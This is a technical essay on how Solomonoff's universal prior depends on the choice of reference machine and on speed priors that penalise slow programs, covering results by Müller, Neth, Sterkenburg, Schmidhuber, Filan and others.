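The constants do not depend on $x$, so they matter less for longer strings, as *Turing Minimalism and the Emergence of Complexity* (2014) points out. A difference of 200 bits is 20% of a complexity of 1,000 bits but only 0.02% of a complexity of a million bits. The usual next step, as *Law without law* (2017) describes, is to pick an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it.

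That step is safe only if the machines are chosen before the string. If two people each fix a machine and then study an ever longer sequence, the complexities per symbol that they assign to it will converge. But Sterkenburg notes that if the string comes first, one can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an extreme example in which $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine there is almost certainly no short program for $s$, so its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2 and raises the complexity of every other string by only one bit. This is consistent with the theorem because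 the program that simulates the second machine on the ordinary one has to contain $s$, and is therefore about a million bits long. Müller thinks the tiny probability is clearly the better answer, but the theory treats all universal machines alike.

### What a 200-bit translator can do

Shorter translators can matter too. Suppose that a translator for programs in language Q takes 200 bits to write in language P. Hypothesis A has a 300-bit program in both languages. Hypothesis B also has a 300-bit program in Q, but its shortest program in P is 500 bits long, made up of the translator followed by the Q program.

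| Language | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 300 bits | 300 bits | 1 to 1 |
| P | 300 bits | 500 bits | $2^{200}$ to 1 |

Changing the language shifts the odds by a factor of $2^{200}$, about $10^{60}$. If A also needed a 200-bit translator in Q, the factor would be $2^{400}$.

Data can reverse this, but a reasoner who uses P reaches even odds only once A's total log loss exceeds B's by 200 bits. How long that takes depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If A treats the data as fair coin tosses and B correctly predicts every symbol with certainty, each symbol adds one bit to the difference, so B reaches even odds after 200 symbols and 99% after 207. If B instead says that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and B is true, each toss adds 0.53 bits on average, and even odds take about 377 tosses. If that probability is 0.51, they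 take about 693,000. A single symbol to which A gave probability zero would rule A out immediately.

Observations cannot favour either of two hypotheses that agree about everything observed so far. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a run of ten zeros. One short Python program prints zeros forever, and a slightly longer one prints ten zeros and then ones. A prior based on the length of Python programs therefore makes another zero more likely, but on some universal machines the second program is shorter. Neth calls these machines "gruesome", after a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise, so every green emerald seen so far is also grue. Someone whose language has a short word for grue and none for green would expect the next emerald to be blue.

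The invariance theorem limits how often a gruesome machine can lead to this mistake. Suppose a natural machine prints zeros forever with a 20-bit program, and the gruesome machine can simulate it with a 200-bit translator. Then the gruesome prior gives every run of zeros a probability of at least $2^{-220}$, so it can give the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less at most 220 times. Those 220 times are a small share of a run of a million zeros, but they could include all of the first ten.

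### Do the predictions agree in the end?

If a computable measure generates the data, Solomonoff's convergence bound applies on every universal machine, so the predictions of any two universal priors approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other, with probability one. Neth also appeals to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Under this theorem, if two priors give probability zero to the same events, each gives probability one to the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinking to zero as both are updated on more of the same data. Universal priors meet this condition because they dominate one another.

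"With probability one" still allows exceptions. In his thesis, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is a second machine and an infinite sequence on which their predictions never converge. He builds the sequence from a construction by Hutter and Muchnik, and corrects his own earlier statement that all universal priors are asymptotically equivalent. No computable source produces such sequences with positive probability, so they matter more to the theory than to a forecaster. A forecaster's difficulty is in the short run, where none of these theorems gives a reason to prefer green to grue.

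### The search for a natural machine

One obvious remedy is to find a reason to prefer some machines. According to Sterkenburg, Kolmogorov hoped that the reasonable choices would differ little from one another. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists as unsolved why the universal prior has a free parameter if it formalises Occam's razor, and whether that makes complexity subjective.

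One could allow only small machines, meaning those with short rule tables. This excludes Müller's machine, whose table contains a million random digits, and it keeps translators short, since a short program can simulate any machine with a short description. But a machine's size also depends on the language used to describe it. A machine that needs few rules as a Turing machine may be clumsy to write as a cellular automaton, and vice versa. Commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* observe that Turing machines favour discrete worlds and have to build up continuous mathematics before they can express Maxwell's equations, while English favours explanations in terms of minds. Allowing only small machines therefore rules out the most contrived ones but still requires a choice of how to measure size.

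Müller tried to avoid that decision by ranking machines according to how easily other machines can simulate them. His contrived machine can simulate the ordinary one after a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs a million bits to simulate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate. This idea can be turned into a probability by feeding random bits to a universal machine. After the machine reads a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so we can say that it has moved to that machine. This random walk continues with 0 and 1 equally likely whenever both lead to universal machines. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be the machine's weight, and averaging $M_U$ with these weights would give a prior that was not tied to any particular machine.

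Müller proved that the walk never settles. He constructs a chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The probability of never leaving is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289,$$

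so the walk has a substantial chance of drifting off forever, and the long-run weight of every machine is zero.

Some restricted sets of machines have stable weights, but Müller shows that none is uniquely natural. Applying the same computable reshuffling of output strings to every machine in such a set produces a new set with equally stable weights, where each reshuffled string has the probability of the original string. If we admit all reshufflings into one set, every string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, which is only possible if that probability is zero.

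Müller interprets a reshuffling as a change of names. A physicist who encodes the state of a gas as a string can list positions before velocities or velocities before positions, and nothing in the gas determines which order is right. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, and he extends the conclusion to all others by an informal argument. That argument is still strong, because any rival proposal also needs a way to encode the world as symbols.

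In 2009 Solomonoff recalled that he had long considered the method's dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw, but he came to see the choice as a way to include prior information. Since choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights for a mixture, this makes him a subjectivist about the prior, within the limits set by dominance.

### The lambda calculus prior

Another candidate is the lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. Its programs, called terms, are functions built from variables by applying one term to another or by turning an expression into a function of one of its variables. The notation has no tape, head or rule table, so it may seem free of a machine's arbitrary features.

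The post *Lambda Calculus Prior* argues that a prior built on lambda calculus would be weaker than Solomonoff's. It distinguishes Turing-universal machines, which can run any other machine's program unchanged after a fixed prefix, from Turing-complete formalisms, which can carry out every computation but may first have to translate the input into their own notation. That translation can lengthen the input by more than a constant.

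The post's construction first draws a random term, with longer terms less likely, and evaluates it. The result should be a list of zeros and ones, possibly endless. If evaluation yields some bits and then stops at a term that is not a list, the procedure keeps those bits as output and feeds in another random term. These further terms replace the coin flips that a monotone machine reads.

Hypotheses that involve chance are harder to handle. To imitate a fair coin, the prior needs a supply of random bits, but a random term is only sometimes the term for 0 or the term for 1. Suppose each has probability 1/8. Drawing the right one then adds three bits of loss per toss, so over a million tosses this method guarantees a loss of at most about three million bits, whereas $M$ guarantees at most one million plus a constant. The remaining probability goes to other terms, such as one that expands into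 ten zeros, which amounts to predicting patterns in the coin flips. The post's author suspects that the prior therefore fails to dominate Levin's class but says that this is unproved. The post claims only that the prior's loss is at most a constant multiple of the loss of any hypothesis in that class, plus a constant.

A commenter had already objected that the comparison is unfair because ordinary lambda calculus has only finite programs, while a monotone machine can read random input forever. In the commenter's view, probabilistic lambda calculus, which adds random choice, is exactly equivalent to monotone machines. The author replies that feeding in new terms endlessly removes the unfairness, but accepts that others may find the construction badly chosen.

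The objection seems right about the formalism, even if the post is right about its own prior. Another comment proposes using terms to calculate probabilities and mixing the results, with less weight on longer terms. As written, the proposal approximates next-symbol probabilities from below. This cannot capture all of Levin's class, which includes $M$, because $M$'s predictions cannot be approximated from below. Terms that approximate the probabilities of whole strings avoid this problem and give an ordinary universal prior. A third suggestion is to "quote" each random term, so that the program receives a string of symbols it can inspect instead of a function it cannot look inside. Sterkenburg's result that the random input need not come from a fair coin suggests that this would also restore dominance.

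Either repair gives one of the usual universal priors, so the lambda calculus is as arbitrary a reference language as any other. Someone still has to decide how much an application adds to a program's length compared with a variable, and which terms stand for 0 and 1.

### Neth's dilemma

The two main difficulties with the universal prior are that it depends on the machine and that nobody can compute it. Its defenders reply to the first that different universal priors converge, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that one cannot give both replies at once.

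Anyone who uses an approximation is using some computable probability measure $p$, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence to which $p$ gives probability zero. A different approximation $p'$ has its own failing sequence, to which $p$ may give positive probability. If it does, the two priors differ on which events have probability zero, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that, in such a case, at least one of the priors gives positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

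Laplace's rule of succession, which never learns the sequence 101010…, shows how this can happen. Let a second predictor put half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on the hypothesis that ones and zeros alternate. After 1010101010, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of 50%, and the second predictor gives it 99.98%. As the pattern continues, the rule stays near 1/2 while the second predictor approaches certainty. Both predictors are computable, and Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of $M$ for a suitable choice of machine and time limit.

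We could accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible. They would then converge, but they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. We could also say that our real prior is $M$ and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could really hold an incomputable prior, but doubts that a physical agent can. Even with a natural machine, we would still have to choose a method of approximation, and the effect of that choice might not disappear with more data either.

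The argument does not show that approximations usually diverge. If the true hypothesis has positive weight under both approximations, their predictions converge on it, as in any Bayesian mixture. But this convergence is no longer guaranteed for every computable source. Neth is right that the defence of $M$ cannot rely on both that guarantee and approximation.

### Does simplicity or dominance do the work?

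Advocates often say that $M$ justifies Occam's razor. They argue that $M$ gives more probability to data with short programs and that its predictions converge to the truth for any computable source, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg finds this argument in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, among other places.

Hutter supports this by claiming that any other lower semicomputable weights $w(\nu)$ are at most a constant times $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The regret bound under the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is therefore at most a constant number of bits worse than under any others. He concludes that weighting by simplicity is optimal among all mixtures over Levin's class.

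Sterkenburg replies that this does not single out any particular mixture. The same $M$ can be written as a mixture in many ways, and he proves that every mixture over Levin's class with lower semicomputable weights has some representation whose weights are optimal in Hutter's sense. The machine that defines $K$ is also arbitrary, so the choice of language now affects the weights instead of the programs.

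He also thinks the larger argument is circular. The predictors with this preference for short programs are exactly the mixtures over Levin's class, and the theorem proves them reliable if the data come from a source in that class. He writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." The proof uses dominance, which some semimeasures have without being universal priors on any machine, so it doesn't require a preference for short programs.

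$M$ also doesn't have to be described in terms of short programs. Suppose the random input comes from a coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten. A program of 100 ones then has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while a program of ten zeros has a probability of only $10^{-10}$, so the longer program gets far more weight. Yet by Sterkenburg's theorem, such coins yield the same set of priors as fair coins when the reference machine is allowed to vary. One of Hutter's results is also in tension with Occam's razor. A predictor that uses only the single shortest program for the data is closer to the razor than $M$, which adds up all programs, but Hutter found that it predicts worse in some respects.

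Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about eventual convergence. Simplicity matters for the speed of learning, since the regret bound is lower for a hypothesis with a 100-bit program than for one that needs 10,000 bits. But those lengths depend on the chosen machine. $M$ is guaranteed to learn quickly only if the true hypothesis has a short program in that machine's language, which is an assumption about the world. Justifying this assumption by appealing to a natural machine would require, as Sterkenburg says, a theorem that natural machines predict more reliably than gruesome ones. Dominance does not provide such a theorem, because it holds equally for both.

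## What changes when slow programs are penalised?

The universal prior $M$ ignores running time. A 100-bit program has weight $2^{-100}$ whether it prints the data in a microsecond or needs longer than the age of the universe. Nobody can compute $M$, partly because a program's weight counts in full however late it prints the data. A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs.

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objects that $M$ assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the ordinary idea of simplicity. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he points out that most files on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours, and very few took days.

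He turned this into a postulate. The total prior probability of all data that cannot be computed within time $t$, even by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to $t$. Data that need more than a million steps would then share about a millionth of the probability. Applying the postulate requires knowing the most efficient way to compute everything.

### The FAST algorithm

To run all programs, we can interleave them, so that one that runs forever doesn't block the rest. The first program gets every second step, the next program gets every second remaining step, and so on. Each program then runs at a fixed fraction of full speed, but that fraction halves with each program in the list. If the list is ordered by length, about a million programs come before the first 20-bit one, which therefore gets roughly one step in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

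Schmidhuber's FAST algorithm, adapted from Levin's search method, divides the time more evenly. In each phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. The table gives the number of programs multiplied by the number of steps each one runs.

| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 1 | | | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 | 4 × 1 | | 8 |
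| 3 | 2 × 4 | 4 × 2 | 8 × 1 | 24 |

Each phase restarts every program from the previous phase with twice as many steps and adds programs that are one bit longer. In phase $i$, the programs of each length share $2^i$ steps, so the phase takes $i2^i$ steps in total. Even with the restarts, all earlier phases together take less time than the current one. In phase 50, a 20-bit program gets about one in every 52 million steps.

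A program that needs $t$ steps to print $x$ first succeeds in phase $\ell(p) + \log_2 t$, rounded up. The smallest value of this sum over all programs is the Levin complexity of $x$:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to the program. Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable, because running FAST until $x$ appears takes a finite, though enormous, time.

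### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, gives phase $i$ the probability $2^{-i}$ and then uses fair coin flips to choose a program:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The notation $p \to_i x$ means that $p$ prints $x$ within its time limit in phase $i$. Schmidhuber also describes a procedure, GUESS, which samples from this prior. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, and if that takes $i$ tosses, it sets a time limit of $2^i$ steps. It then runs the machine, tossing a coin for each input bit the machine reads and halving the time limit each time. Most runs are short, but the expected running time is infinite, because a limit of $2^i$ steps has probability $2^{-i}$, so every $i$ adds the same amount to the average.

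Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has a simpler form, up to a constant factor:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

A program first succeeds in phase $i \approx \ell(p) + \log_2 t$, where it contributes $2^{-i} \cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$, or about $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t$. Later phases add half that amount, then a quarter, and so on, so together they only double the total. Length counts twice because a longer program gets less time in each phase and is also less likely to be generated by the coin flips.

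Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which length counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Suppose two programs print the same string. Program A is 20 bits long and takes $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion. Program B is 40 bits long and takes $2^6$ steps, or 64.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ | A ahead by $2^{20}$ |
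| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-46}$ | B ahead by $2^{4}$ |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-86}$ | A ahead by $2^{16}$ |

Program B is 20 bits longer than program A but $2^{24}$ times faster. Under $S_{Kt}$, a program must be twice as fast to make up for each extra bit, so B needs to be only $2^{20}$ times faster to match A's weight, and it exceeds that. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, a program must be four times as fast for each extra bit, so B would need to be $2^{40}$ times faster. Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, therefore gives speed less weight relative to brevity than the later $S_{Kt}$ does.

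The result also depends on the reference machine. Changing it alters $M$ by at most a constant factor, but can also change running times. Filan and colleagues assume only that one machine simulates another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If a different machine squared both running times in the example, B would be ahead by a factor of $2^{28}$ under $S_{Kt}$ and $2^8$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which reverses the ranking under $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

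Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate as an upper bound. The strings that no program prints within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$, up to a constant factor for $S_{\text{Fast}}$. For $S_{Kt}$, Filan and colleagues prove this by taking the shortest such strings, meaning those whose proper prefixes can all be printed within $t$ steps. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so the programs that print them form a prefix-free set, and by the Kraft inequality their weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ sum to at most 1. Each of these programs takes more than $t$ steps, so dividing each weight by the program's running time gives a total of at most $1/t$.

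In the long run, only the fastest programs matter. Suppose a program $q$ prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $f(n)$ steps. Under $S_{Kt}$, programs that need at least $g(n)$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/g(n)$, while $q$ alone has $2^{-\ell(q)}/f(n)$. If $g$ grows faster than $f$, the slow programs' share of the total weight shrinks to zero. Schmidhuber proved the corresponding result for $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

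However, a faster program can take a very long time to overtake a shorter, slower one. A 40-bit program that takes $n$ steps overtakes a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps after about a million symbols under $S_{Kt}$, and after about a trillion under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. If the faster program had 1,000 bits, it would overtake the 20-bit program only after $2^{980}$ symbols, even under $S_{Kt}$.

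### How well do speed priors predict?

Computer scientists usually call a computation efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^3$. Before 2016, nobody had proved a bound on the prediction errors of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ except for data drawn from a similar prior.

Deterministic sequences are the easiest case. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols in $n^3$ steps, then $S_{Kt}$ gives them a probability of at least $2^{-1000}/n^3$. Its total log loss over a million symbols is therefore at most 1,060 bits, compared with 1,000 for $M$. The bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is about 2,060 bits, because it counts the program's length twice. If a program can print a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors either speed prior makes on it grows at most logarithmically with the number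 of symbols.

For random data, Filan and colleagues assume that the source $\mu$ is estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss over $n$ symbols of a predictor that knows $\mu$, with the loss on each symbol between 0 and 1. The expected total loss of a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ exceeds this by at most

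$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n},$$

where $D_n$ is the divergence, or expected regret in log loss, of $S_{Kt}$ against $\mu$. The theorem's main claim is that $D_n$ grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$. For $M$ it never exceeds a constant. If $D_n$ has reached 100 and the informed predictor has made 10,000 errors, the bound allows 2,200 more.

A fair coin shows where the logarithm comes from. A program can consist of a $c$-bit instruction to copy its input, followed by the $n$ tosses. This program runs in about $n$ steps, so $S_{Kt}$ gives every sequence of $n$ tosses a probability of at least about $2^{-c-n}/n$. The true probability is $2^{-n}$, so the regret is at most about $c + \log_2 n$ bits. The time penalty accounts for the $\log_2 n$ term, which is only about 20 bits after a million tosses.

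For other sources, the proof replaces the copying instruction with a decoder. The decoder reads its input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and divides that range into one interval per possible output, each as wide as that output's estimated probability. Once the digits place the number in a single interval, the decoder prints the corresponding symbol. The shortest input that produces $x$ is at most two bits longer than the negative logarithm of the estimated probability of $x$. Because the decoder runs in polynomial time, $S_{Kt}(x)$ is at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial in $n$ and $-\log_2 \mu(x)$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the theorem.

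This proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because the random bits are part of the program's length. A program that copies $n$ tosses now gives them a probability of about $2^{-2n}$, and for most sequences no other program does much better, because there are too few short programs to cover them all. The regret against a fair coin is therefore about one bit per toss. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ may still predict the likelier symbol, because it is a semimeasure and the regret may come from missing probability that lowers both symbols' probabilities alike. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the proof guarantees a probability of only about $\mu(x)^2$. A prior proportional to that square would turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1, which is overconfident but still predicts heads. Filan and colleagues leave the question open and suspect that their theorem for random sources does not hold for $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

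### How long does it take to compute them?

Running FAST for enough phases and adding up the contributions gives either speed prior to any desired accuracy. The error after $k$ phases is the amount the remaining phases would add. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, this is at most $2^{-k}$, because phase $i$ has probability $2^{-i}$. The bound for $S_{Kt}$ is much weaker. There are $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits, each with a weight of $2^{-(k+1)}$ divided by its running time, which may be only the $k+1$ steps needed to read its bits. Together these programs could contribute $1/(k+1)$.

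Suppose the prior gives $x$ a probability of $2^{-20}$, and we want an answer accurate to 1%. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, 27 phases are enough, or about seven billion steps. For $S_{Kt}$, the same calculation gives about 210 million phases, and the last one alone takes more than $2^{210{,}000{,}000}$ steps. In general, the probability of a string of $n$ symbols may be as low as about $2^{-2n}$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and $2^{-n}$ under $S_{Kt}$. The method therefore takes exponential time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, for $S_{Kt}$. These are upper limits, and a different method might be faster.

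Neither $S_{Kt}$ nor $S_{\text{Fast}}$ can be approximated closely in polynomial time. If $S_{Kt}$ could be, then Putnam's construction, which always writes the symbol that the predictor considers less likely, would also produce a sequence in polynomial time. By the loss theorem, the predictor can make at most about $\log n$ errors on the first $n$ symbols of such a sequence. But it would be wrong on every symbol, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, since it too learns every deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. More generally, no polynomial-time predictor can learn every such sequence, just as no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

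These are worst cases. If a program $q$ prints the first $n$ symbols of the actual sequence in $f(n)$ steps, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ gives those symbols a probability of at least $2^{-2\ell(q)}/f(n)$, so the number of phases needed grows only logarithmically with $f(n)$. Prediction also requires the probability of the other continuation. That probability is not too small either, because a program can run $q$ for $n$ symbols and then print the wrong next symbol, and specifying $n$ takes only about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Filan and colleagues conclude that on a sequence printable in polynomial time, $S_{\text{Fast}}$'s predictions take polynomial time, while their method for $S_{Kt}$ still takes exponential time.

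This is consistent with the impossibility proof. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ assigns the sequence built to defeat it a probability that at least halves with every symbol, so the time needed to print that sequence grows exponentially rather than polynomially.

The result is less practical than it sounds, because the number of steps contains a factor of $2^{2\ell(q)}$. This factor doesn't depend on $n$, so it doesn't affect whether the time is polynomial in $n$, but for a 100-bit program it is about $10^{60}$. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* uses a version of the speed prior that fixes the program length and stops after a finite time. This version is finitely computable, but its values aren't guaranteed to approach those of the full prior.

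$S_{Kt}$ thus has better guarantees for random data, while $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is easier to compute. This is because program length counts twice in $S_{\text{Fast}}$, so the contribution of programs shrinks quickly with their length, but every random bit in the data is also penalised.

### Can any efficient predictor do as well?

Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, had already studied prediction for sources with simple mechanisms. As Filan and colleagues describe his result, Vovk first sets two limits on calculating the probability of a string of $n$ symbols: how many bits of the source's description the machine may read, and how long it may run. If the first limit is logarithmic in $n$ and the second is polynomial, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source within those limits. The logarithmic limit matters because it leaves only polynomially many descriptions, few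 enough to try them all.

The drawback is that the polynomial has to be chosen in advance. A predictor designed for sources that take $n^2$ steps has no guarantee for a source that takes $n^3$. $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomials at once, but no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it. The construction used against the speed priors shows that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

That construction produces a sequence tailored to one predictor, but if one-way functions exist, cryptography provides sequences that defeat all efficient predictors at once. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe that they exist. A pseudorandom generator built from such a function expands a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient method can distinguish from coin tosses.

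Suppose such a generator has a 5,000-bit program and a 256-bit seed, and takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols. $S_{Kt}$ loses at most about 5,300 bits on the first million symbols, because the generator and its seed form a program of 5,256 bits. An efficient predictor that doesn't know the seed does no better than guessing and loses about a million bits. $S_{Kt}$ in effect tries all $2^{256}$ seeds, and there is no efficient shortcut if one-way functions exist.

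According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed in a 1990 paper that an efficient method for continuing the output of any polynomial-time machine exists exactly when one-way functions do not. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) develops this result for a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method. Their prior, $Q^t$, applies a sharp time limit instead of a gradual penalty. $Q^t(x)$ is the probability that the reference machine outputs $x$ when fed $t$ random bits and stopped after $t$ steps.

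If there are no one-way functions, a single polynomial-time algorithm can provably learn to predict any efficiently generated source with a hidden initial state of $s$ bits. It needs a number of observations proportional to $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ to bring its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that no such learner exists if one-way functions do, even with polynomially many observations and a modest accuracy requirement. It also proves a similar impossibility result for quantum computers that predict quantum data, assuming that a quantum counterpart of one-way functions exists.

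Drawing a sample from $Q^t$ is easy, taking only $t$ coin tosses and $t$ steps of computation. Computing the probability of a given string is harder, because it requires knowing how many of the $2^t$ possible inputs produce that string. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) states that being able to do this efficiently is roughly equivalent to there being no one-way functions. The paper's learning method avoids the problem because it needs only approximate samples.

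In a later paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) assume that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. This assumption, too, would imply that one-way functions do not exist. They use it to construct a universal predictor that works for every source with a program of $s$ bits and a running time of $t$. The predictor runs in time polynomial in $t$.

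They also prove, without this assumption, that there is a family of polynomial-time predictors such that, if any efficient method can predict a source's next bit to a fixed accuracy, some member of the family can too. An efficient method can also compress such a source well by encoding the data block by block, using the earlier blocks to encode each new one. As in Vovk's case, the exponent of the polynomial has to suit the source, and they note that the method may be too slow for practical use. But matching every efficient predictor is a more attainable goal than computing $S_{Kt}$.

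The questions that Filan and colleagues raised about the speed priors themselves appear to remain open. They asked whether the loss bounds can be improved, and how much of the gap between polynomial and exponential time can be closed. They also suggested mixing probability measures directly, each discounted by its computation time. Their proof of the loss bounds would also apply to this mixture if the measures are computable in polynomial time, but they did not know how hard the mixture would be to compute.

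### Do time penalties favour lookup tables?

The fastest way to print a known string is to store it and copy it out. A prior based only on speed would therefore favour a lookup table over any program that finds a pattern. This would make learning impossible, because a table of the first $n$ symbols gives no reason to expect one continuation over another.

The speed priors avoid this because they penalise the logarithm of the running time. A table of 1,000 symbols needs about 1,000 bits and takes about 1,000 steps, so its penalty under $S_{Kt}$ is roughly $1{,}000 + 10 = 1{,}010$ bits. A 100-bit program that takes $n^3 \approx 2^{30}$ steps has a penalty of $100 + 30 = 130$ bits, so its prior weight is about $2^{880}$ times the table's. The table would get more weight only if the program took more than about $2^{910}$ steps.

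The objection does apply to heavier penalties. If every step added a whole bit, as it would with weights of $2^{-\ell(p)-t}$, the table would total 2,000 bits and the $n^3$ program more than a billion. Even a 100-bit program that took only three steps per symbol would total 3,100 bits and get less weight than the table. This limit matters for anyone who wants a sharper penalty for another purpose, such as guarding against deceptive AI systems, which *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses.

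### What if physics is slow?

A true theory may be slow to simulate. The best general methods for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, yet physicists do not regard this as evidence against quantum mechanics. It is unclear why a prior should penalise a theory for being slow to simulate.

Schmidhuber proposes that the universe may be the output of a computation with limited resources. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to compute all possible universes and is clever enough to use FAST. An observer in one of these universes can infer that the programmer had enough resources to reach the phase that produced the observer, but not how many more phases will follow. Schmidhuber derives the speed prior by assuming that large amounts of computing time are less likely than small ones, and that the probability of anything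 needing more than $n$ steps is inversely proportional to $n$.

He draws several predictions from it. If each moment of the universe's history takes about the same time to compute, the probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$. Apparently random events such as the decay of a neutron should come from a short, fast pseudorandom program, which physicists could look for. In the lecture, he also predicts that large-scale universal quantum computers will not work well because they would need too many computational resources.

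The argument depends on its assumptions about the programmer, and someone who does not already think that a resource-limited computation produces the universe has no reason to accept the $1/n$ rule as a fact about physics. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the predictions about randomness are hard to test. For example, the second billion binary digits of $\pi$ look random although a short program produces them, and a search for the right program could take arbitrarily long.

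The prediction about randomness also depends on the choice of speed prior. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, histories with $n$ truly random bits have a combined probability of about $2^{-n}$, so a pseudorandom explanation soon becomes far more likely. Under $S_{Kt}$, the combined probability falls only in proportion to $1/n$, just as it does for a deterministic program that prints one symbol per step. The time penalty alone therefore gives little reason to doubt that neutrons decay at random. Schmidhuber also doubts it for a separate reason, because he assumes that a finite program computes the whole history without random input.

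Even without the Great Programmer, the objection is weaker than it looks, because the penalty under $S_{Kt}$ is logarithmic in running time. If simulating one experiment on 300 particles takes $2^{300}$ steps, and the data come from a million repetitions, the full simulation takes about $2^{320}$ steps and the penalty is about 320 bits. A faster theory that makes worse predictions might have more weight at first, but it would lose that lead after a few hundred bits of extra log loss.

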